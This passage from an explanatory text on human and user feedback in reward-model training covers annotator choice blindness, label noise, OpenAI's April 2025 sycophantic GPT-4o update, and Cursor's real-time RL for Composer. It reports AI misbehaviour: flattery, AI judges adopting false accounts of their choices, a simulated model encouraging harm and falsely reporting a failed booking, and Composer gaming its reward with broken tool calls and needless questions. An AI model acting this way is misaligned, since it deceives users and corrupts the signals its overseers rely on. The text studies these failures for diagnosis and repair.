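Wu ran a similar experiment in which 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public preference dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain the choice. Each worker saw four pages that showed the answer they had rejected. Workers did not object to 182 of these 200 swaps (91%). AI raters sorted the explanations by which answer each described, and Wu checked the results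 by hand.

| What the explanation described | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The answer the worker had rejected | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

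In 42 cases, workers explained a preference for an answer they had rejected. One worker had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". Explanations after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a company could not easily filter them out.

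But only about a fifth of the swaps produced an explanation of this kind. The 69 explanations that described the original choice would be correct if a company trained on them. Those workers may have typed what they remembered without rereading the page, so they missed the swap but knew their reasons. The 71 vague explanations would be of little use whatever the worker had chosen.

The result means that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is right. But the 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because annotation software records a choice before anyone explains it and doesn't normally swap the answers.

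Several features of the experiment made swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one answer, while professional annotation tools often show both. Many of the choices were probably close, since workers agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Some workers may have had no settled view, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with other raters. The sample was also small. The 200 swaps came from 50 people who saw four each, and 39 of them objected to none, so the swaps are less informative than 200 separate people would be.

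### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, people picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when something is unexpected. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, while others took the mismatch to be part of the experiment and made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

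A second experiment with 23 people used black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar faces, as the 2005 study had. This time people picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so they may have missed many of them. The memory test is also indirect, because someone who remembers which picture they chose can work out afterwards that it was swapped. In Wu's experiment, nine workers who had never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end.

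The difference between missing a swap and keeping quiet about it matters for deciding whether to ask people for reasons, though Wu argues that it doesn't matter in practice because the company receives the same data. A worker who knowingly goes along with a mistake is being polite or wants to finish the task. Telling workers that the software sometimes makes mistakes, and giving them a button to report one, might get that worker to speak up, but it would not help someone who doesn't know their own reasons.

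There is also good evidence that people often do know why they chose something. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. People then reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third that used films. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

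Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights accurately. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that an observer cannot work out. A language model that writes a rationale for an annotator's choice is in the observer's position, but it usually works from one choice instead of 100.

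These findings are compatible with the stockings experiment. The homes came with a table of attributes, and people reported on things they had deliberately compared. The stockings were chosen because of their position, which nobody would have thought of as a reason. Similarly, annotators may be fairly reliable when they say that a wrong opening time decided their choice, but much less reliable about the effect of bullet points or of which answer appeared on the left. Morris and colleagues caution that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has set out for them, and a chatbot's answer doesn't come with a table of attributes.

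### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

Companies could replace annotators with AI judges, so Wu tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then called it "focused, clear, and relevant" after the false message.

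The models could still see their first reply, so most could find the mistake by rereading it. When Wu limited that reply to a choice with no explanation, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every mistake.

When the message correctly named a model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. If a company lets an AI judge see a user's opinion, the judge may therefore repeat that opinion and supply new reasons for it.

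### How many wrong labels a reward model can hide

Wrong labels get into preference data. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

To measure the effect of such errors, Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 preference pairs and trained two small reward models on the results. Wu measured signal as the average lead in score that a model gave the preferred answer. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this lead in the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

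Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, which puts A ahead by ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If a bug reverses 20% of the labels at random, A appears to win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and its lead shrinks by more than half, to about 1.05 points. A still ranks first, so a test that checks only the order would not detect the bug.

A smaller lead does no harm if the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, so Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. A model trained on clean labels judged the picks. The benefit shrank as more labels were wrong and vanished at 50%, where the labels are random. Even at 50%, the reward model's own scores rose as it had more answers to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. That model was partly ranking answers by length.

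The harm from wrong labels depends as much on which pairs are mislabeled as on how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left most of it intact. The AI judges also accepted a false account of their choice most readily on close pairs, and Grassi's participants, who were less confident about such pairs, were less likely to report a swap on them.

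### Testing a stated reason

Wu suggests asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, though the experiments did not test this. An annotator who writes "the facts must be right" before seeing the museum answers cannot have invented the criterion to fit the choice, and the company can check whether the choice follows it. But people often discover what they want only when an answer lacks it, like the shoppers who named a toothpaste brand only after an agent had started to ignore it. Writing down a criterion may also make people apply it more strictly.

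Asking about one feature at a time, as Peng and colleagues did, is closer to the conditions in which people accurately reported how much weight they gave each feature. This method works even if annotators cannot put their reasons into words. But an annotator who says that A is more accurate, shorter and less friendly has not said which difference decided the choice. The questions also cover only features that the developer thought of, which are unlikely to include an answer's position on the screen.

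A more direct way to test an annotator's explanation is to change only the feature they named and ask them to choose again. If someone says they preferred A because it was shorter, the company can cut B to the same length without changing its content or tone, then show them the pair again. If length was the whole reason, they should now pick each answer about half the time. If they keep picking A, something else influenced their choice.

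One repeated choice proves little, because people are inconsistent. Suppose annotators repeat a choice 75% of the time when the change doesn't matter to them, and 50% of the time when it removes their whole reason. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, one repeated choice raises the probability that length was not the reason to only 60%. Repeating the choice in 15 of 20 such pairs raises it to 93%. The test therefore works better for a reason that many annotators give, or that one person gives often, than for a single rejection.

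It can also be hard to change one feature of a text and nothing else. Correcting an opening time is easy, but making an answer friendlier usually makes it longer too. Peng and colleagues expect the same difficulty when they exchange features the annotator did not mention, and they give toxicity as an example. They assume that the annotator's choice would stay the same after each exchange, and they add the new pairs to the training data without asking the annotator. Showing annotators a random sample of those pairs would reveal how often the assumption is wrong.

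## GPT-4o and the thumbs-down button

A company can show a paid annotator the same pair of answers twice, but an ordinary user usually leaves only a click. In April 2025 OpenAI added such clicks to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

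### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included other changes, some meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

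Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was trusting its test results over the testers' impressions.

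The A/B test was a weak check on this problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

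### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI had combined several changes, so it could be more confident about what it had changed than about what had caused the sycophancy.

| Claim | How OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on clicks | Stated as fact |
| The new model was noticeably more sycophantic | Stated as fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
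| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Changes that each looked beneficial caused sycophancy in combination | An "early assessment" that they "may" have |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the click reward, which would have measured how much the clicks contributed. It is also unclear how new the practice was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI was apparently using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the company may already have used the clicks in some other way.

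### How clicks reward agreement

OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and clicks thumbs-down when the assistant advises against it. The assistant may have made a calculation error, the user may not know how risky restaurants are, or the user may know the risk and have wanted encouragement. A reward based on clicks lowers the candid answer's score in all three cases.

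How much harm this does depends on how much the clicks count. Suppose that

total reward = m·(main reward) + w·(click reward)

A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight m of 1 and clicks have a weight w, the candid answer totals 1.0 + 0.4w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.6. That threshold falls if something else weakens the main reward.

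| Weight of main reward (m) | Weight of clicks (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The candid answer still scores higher if the only change is adding clicks with a weight of 0.5, or cutting the main reward's weight to 0.8. The flattering answer scores higher only when both changes are made. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how OpenAI could have tested its changes separately, found nothing wrong, and still released a sycophantic model.

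Training can turn a small lead in reward into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training. If there are only two possible answers, their formula reduces to

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(s·lead)

where s is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. With m at 1 and w at 0.7, flattery leads by 0.05. A model that flattered 20% of the time before training would do so 40% of the time if s is 20, and 83% of the time if s is 60.

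To find out how common such leads are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, having more answers to pick from increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others. They did not test OpenAI's click signal, so its rate could be higher or lower.

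Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than candid ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average difference in reward is the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average is 0.9·ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1·ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09, which favours the candid answers. Strong rejections of dangerous flattery can therefore keep a reward model from favouring flattery on average, provided raters recognise the danger when they click.

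Users may be worse placed than paid raters to recognize sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people sometimes reward an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief because they hold that belief themselves. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. They have not tested this, but every thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the request.

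Researchers had seen worse behaviour in simulations months before the incident. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error.

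In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Average satisfaction can rise when this happens, so the harmful model might look like an improvement in an A/B test. Filtering the training conversations with an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues deliberately simulated users whose feedback a model could exploit, so their results show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does so with real users.

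### Limiting the effect of clicks

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes but did not promise to stop training on clicks. In the first, it said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and give users more control over the assistant's personality. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

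Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help with advice that users come to regret. Someone who invests in the restaurant and loses their savings may think less of the assistant a year later. But a user who never finds out that the advice was bad will stay satisfied with it.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic during training. In the example with a lead of 0.05, that penalty is also 0.05, and the model would still flatter people 20% of the time, as it did before training. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model may learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version of the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar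 one reduced sycophancy.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) suggests a different safeguard, rewarding users' reactions only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. If OpenAI had required a main reward of at least 0.9, the flattering answer, at 0.7, would have earned nothing for users' reactions, however many users liked it. The safeguard works only if the main reward model penalises flattery.

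The researchers proposed the rule after training a chat model to earn "love" reactions from its users. The share of its messages that included "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye mid-conversation.

### Features that accompany good answers

People tend to send a "love" reaction at the end of a conversation, when the assistant is saying goodbye anyway. They weren't asking it to say goodbye more often, but the reward model misattributed the reaction to the goodbye, which only accompanied what they liked.

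Agreement may get undeserved credit in the same way. If users are usually right, most correct answers will agree with them. A reward model that can't check the facts could then learn to reward agreement itself, even if no rater cares about it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger example, in which the reward did not come from clicks. It traces the growing number of goblins and gremlins in the metaphors of OpenAI's models to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward was supposed to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

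The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with it. The company suspects that later training reused some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also had the habit.

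Robotics researchers studied this problem before it became familiar from chatbots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so human bias did not affect them. The reward models were nearly always right about new comparisons of the same kind, but robots trained on them often failed.

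| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the direction itself, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The accuracy test did not reveal the mistake because the comparisons contained few movements behind the head.

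Tien and colleagues varied what the reward model could observe. Removing irrelevant features, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The reward model needed that feature. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. Noise in the comparisons also made the robots perform much worse, while the reward model's accuracy stayed high. The researchers recommend asking for new comparisons as a robot learns, which would give people a chance to reject the spoon behind the head.

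### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

More recent methods try to keep irrelevant features of an answer from affecting a reward model's score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train the model to give the same score when those features change, and report less length bias and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine an answer's quality from those that don't, such as length, and filters out the latter before scoring.

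Developers often don't know in advance which irrelevant features a reward model will pick up. Few people would have thought to list goblins. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore start from the features that should matter. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy and relevance.
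2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They train the reward model on the original comparisons and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model found difficult.

The ties discourage the reward model from relying on style. If a question about photosynthesis gets two answers about a museum's opening hours, both are useless, so the longer or friendlier one should not score higher.

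In one set of RewardBench tests, which measure how often a reward model picks the better answer, Crome scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model and 82.5% for an earlier method with artificial pairs. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. Crome also beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect a choice, such as paraphrasing or added punctuation. It sometimes did slightly worse on ordinary chat. In the Bradley-Terry version of the same model, it scored 65.8% on difficult chat questions, compared with 69.2% for the earlier method.

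Crome relies on a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good. If the list includes "supportive", the reward model will learn to reward support more strongly. The ties may also reduce a bias toward agreement less than a bias toward length, because pairing an answer with an unrelated question leaves its length unchanged but removes the opinion it agreed with. Crome's theory also assumes that each rewrite changes only one quality, and such rewrites are hard to produce.

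### Listing what the data rewards

A developer can also look for accompanying features before training. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds 32 recurring differences between the answers in a set of preference pairs. A language model describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how much it affects an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

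In data from LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect found there with the tool. In the strongest cases, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Movva and colleagues swapped which answer was marked as the winner in up to 1,000 of these pairs, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other abilities hardly changed. Guessing would score 25% on that test.

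In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A reward model trained on these choices might also give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability when people had asked about it.

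Movva and colleagues caution that the tool finds correlations and can't show which features caused people's choices. The list is still useful as a warning, because a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. OpenAI might have found "agrees with the user" on such a list before it trained on users' clicks, although the tool would have needed adapting, because it works on pairs of answers and a thumbs-up rates only one.

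Asking the person who made a choice is another way to check which features led to it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had about 900 people make 20 choices each, half between films and half between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred about them, for example that they loved emotional depth, and could correct it.

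For the dilemmas, letting people remove wrong inferences made the system 4.5 points more accurate on choices it had not seen, and letting them adjust the strength of each inference added 2.3 points. For films, adjusting added 2.6 points, but removing had no significant effect (−0.7 points). The researchers have not tried these corrections with chatbot answers. The features their system found for those answers captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas.

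In all four groups, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections, even in the film group, where the corrections had not made the predictions more accurate. A developer who asked only which profile people liked would have counted the film group's corrections as a success.

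## Cursor's coding model, trained on its users' reactions

OpenAI withdrew its click-trained version of GPT-4o within days. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can release a new version of its own coding model, Composer, several times a day, each trained on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company does this.

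### A new version every five hours

Users don't have to click anything, because Cursor's software turns what they do with Composer's work into a training signal. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
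4. It tests the new version for significant regressions. One of the tests is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because users' reactions to an old version may be to behaviour that the current one no longer has. Training on old reactions is also more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor uses real users because a realistic simulated person is much harder to build than a simulated computer.

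Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a rate of 10 dissatisfied messages per 100 would fall to about 9.7. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the model was trained on, since part of its reward comes from its edits. Both can miss bad output, because users may not notice a faulty edit or may give up without complaining.

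Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, its autocomplete model. It reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly stopped making suggestions they would have rejected. This helps in autocomplete, where unwanted suggestions are distracting, but Composer learned to avoid rejections in less useful ways.

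### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

Suppose a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a broken call earns 0. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, training with a strength s of 10 would raise the share of such tasks on which the model makes broken calls from 2% to 89%.

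The company's statistics could improve even as users get less help. If Composer succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its recorded success rate is 55%. If every hard task then ends in a broken call and disappears from the data, the recorded rate rises to 90%.

Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example, if a broken call also loses 1 point, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success.

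The second failure was harder to repair. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk of the reward meant this incentive never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they don't say what they changed.

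Many developers want an agent to ask when instructions are ambiguous, so penalising every question would have been a mistake. One possible fix is to deduct a small amount for each question and also give the question the score of the edit that follows. The table assumes that the deduction is 0.1 points and that an answer raises the chance of success from 20% to 80% only when the request was ambiguous.

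| Task | Edit at once | Ask, if questions score zero | Ask, with the cost and the later edit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and clear | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hard but clear | −0.6 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Ambiguous | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

When questions score zero, the model gets the most reward by asking one on every task it would probably fail. The repaired reward instead favors asking only when the answer would help.

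Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real users are trying to get work done, and that each trick works like a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. But GPT-4o's users rewarded flattery, so a reward can fail to capture what users want without anyone complaining. Composer's two tricks were also unusually easy to detect, because a company can count broken calls and missing edits.

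### The risk in leaving rejections out

Cursor's rule for invalid tool calls was a simple filter by cause. Cursor left these failures out of training because it treated them as irrelevant to the quality of the model's coding. Any scheme that excludes some rejections has the same risk of training the model to do more of whatever gets its poor results excluded.

Singh and colleagues, for example, would exclude a clinician's override from the training data if the clinician agreed with the advice but lacked time. If a company trained its software this way for many rounds, the software could learn to write longer plans. Clinicians might override a poor plan that takes two minutes to read because it is poor, and training would penalise it. If an equally poor plan took twenty minutes to read, they might override it because they had no time to read it, and the filter would remove that override. Similarly,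 a coding agent could learn not to read the project's files if its developer excluded every rejection caused by missing context. Users would supply the facts themselves, and the agent's mistakes would appear to result from missing information.

The filter creates this incentive when the model's behaviour can affect which rejections are removed. Leaving out a random tenth of all rejections would not create it. A developer can watch for the problem by tracking how the share of rejections removed changes between versions, and by checking a random sample of those removed by hand.

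A similar problem can arise when a model's attempt exceeds the maximum length. Some researchers leave such attempts out of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one team that found this made outputs grow too quickly and others that had mixed results. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out the overlong attempts, and it kept them in its data.

### One score for hundreds of steps

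Even when a rejection clearly reflects a model error, the developer has to find the step that caused it. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before anyone judges the result. Cursor trained Composer 2 by applying the final reward to every token the model produced in an attempt, including the summaries it wrote for itself. If an attempt succeeds despite one bad call, this kind of training makes the bad call slightly more likely too.

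Error messages don't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that they often show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure.

Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta asked people what was wrong with a chatbot's replies. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), paid workers talked to chatbots that wrote a search query, read the results and then composed a reply. After each reply, the worker said whether the bot needed a better query, needed to make better use of the results, had some other problem, or had done well. The worker then supplied a better query, marked the relevant passage or wrote a better reply.

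In the first round of training data, workers found fault with 18,655 replies. They blamed the query for 28% of these, the use of the results for 37%, and something else, usually the reply itself, for 35%. A system that attributed every rejection to a badly written reply would have changed the wrong component almost two thirds of the time.

| Training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
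|---|---|---|
| None on this feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Better final replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each component | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each component, plus good/bad ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to each component helped SeeKeR more than BlenderBot 2, probably because SeeKeR writes out what it has taken from the search results before it replies, so training can correct that step directly. BlenderBot 2 has no such step. After it was trained on the corrections, workers blamed its queries less often (8.4% of replies, down from 12.1%) but its use of the results more often (20.8%, up from 18.6%).

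The workers were paid to answer these questions. Xu and colleagues warn that asking ordinary users for so much detail might discourage them from using the system. A chatbot with three components also needs only a short menu, while a coding agent's user would have to search through hundreds of steps.

### A hint at the faulty step

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes a way to correct a single step. In its example, Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found" and carries on with valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore gives the step its own correction:

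1. It inserts a short hint just before the faulty step, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
2. It runs the model with the hint to see how likely each possible next token now is. This version of the model is the teacher.
3. It adjusts the model without the hint, the student, so that its probabilities at that step move towards the teacher's.

Training on the overall reward continues alongside. Because teacher and student are the same model with different information, researchers call this self-distillation.

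The loss is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Cursor doesn't print its formula, but a common version for one token is

loss = Σ p(v)·ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is zero when p and q are equal for every token. Suppose each tool name is one token and the student gives the missing tool a probability of 70%, a valid one 20% and everything else 10%. With the hint, the teacher gives them 5%, 85% and 10%. The loss is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.85) + 0 ≈ 1.56. If training moves the student to 30%, 60% and 10%, the loss falls to about 0.33.

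Cursor used the method for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the model communicates, but doesn't report how much it helped. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a very similar method. After a failed attempt, the model reads the whole record, chooses up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. The training then applies only to those steps. The table gives the average success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, one for calling functions and one for using apps.

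| Training | Function calling | App tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| One score for the whole attempt | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback applied to the whole attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| A score and, where possible, a hint for every step | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| A hint at the first faulty step only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Hints at up to three faulty steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

To test placement separately, Yeo and colleagues gave an untrained model the same feedback either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty step. Success on function calling rose by 2.7 points with feedback at the start and by 8.7 points with feedback just before the faulty step.

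Showing the teacher a complete correct solution can work less well than showing it a critique of the student's own steps. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that a teacher with a reference solution lowered the probability of almost everything the student had written, including correct steps, because the solution's wording and approach were different. A teacher with a step-by-step critique mostly lowered the probability of the faulty steps. The best average accuracy was 35.8% with critiques and 30.6% with reference solutions. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best point in training for each method.

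### Using the user's reply as the hint

Cursor's example starts from an error message, but a user's complaint can also serve as a hint, as in the training on chat logs by Kleine Buening and colleagues. They give each token of the original answer a credit:

credit = ln P(token, given the request and the next message) − ln P(token, given the request)

If a user asks for a more formal email and the probability of "Hey" falls from 20% to 2%, the word's credit is ln(0.02/0.2) ≈ −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely.

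The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. They simulated a user who preferred short, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

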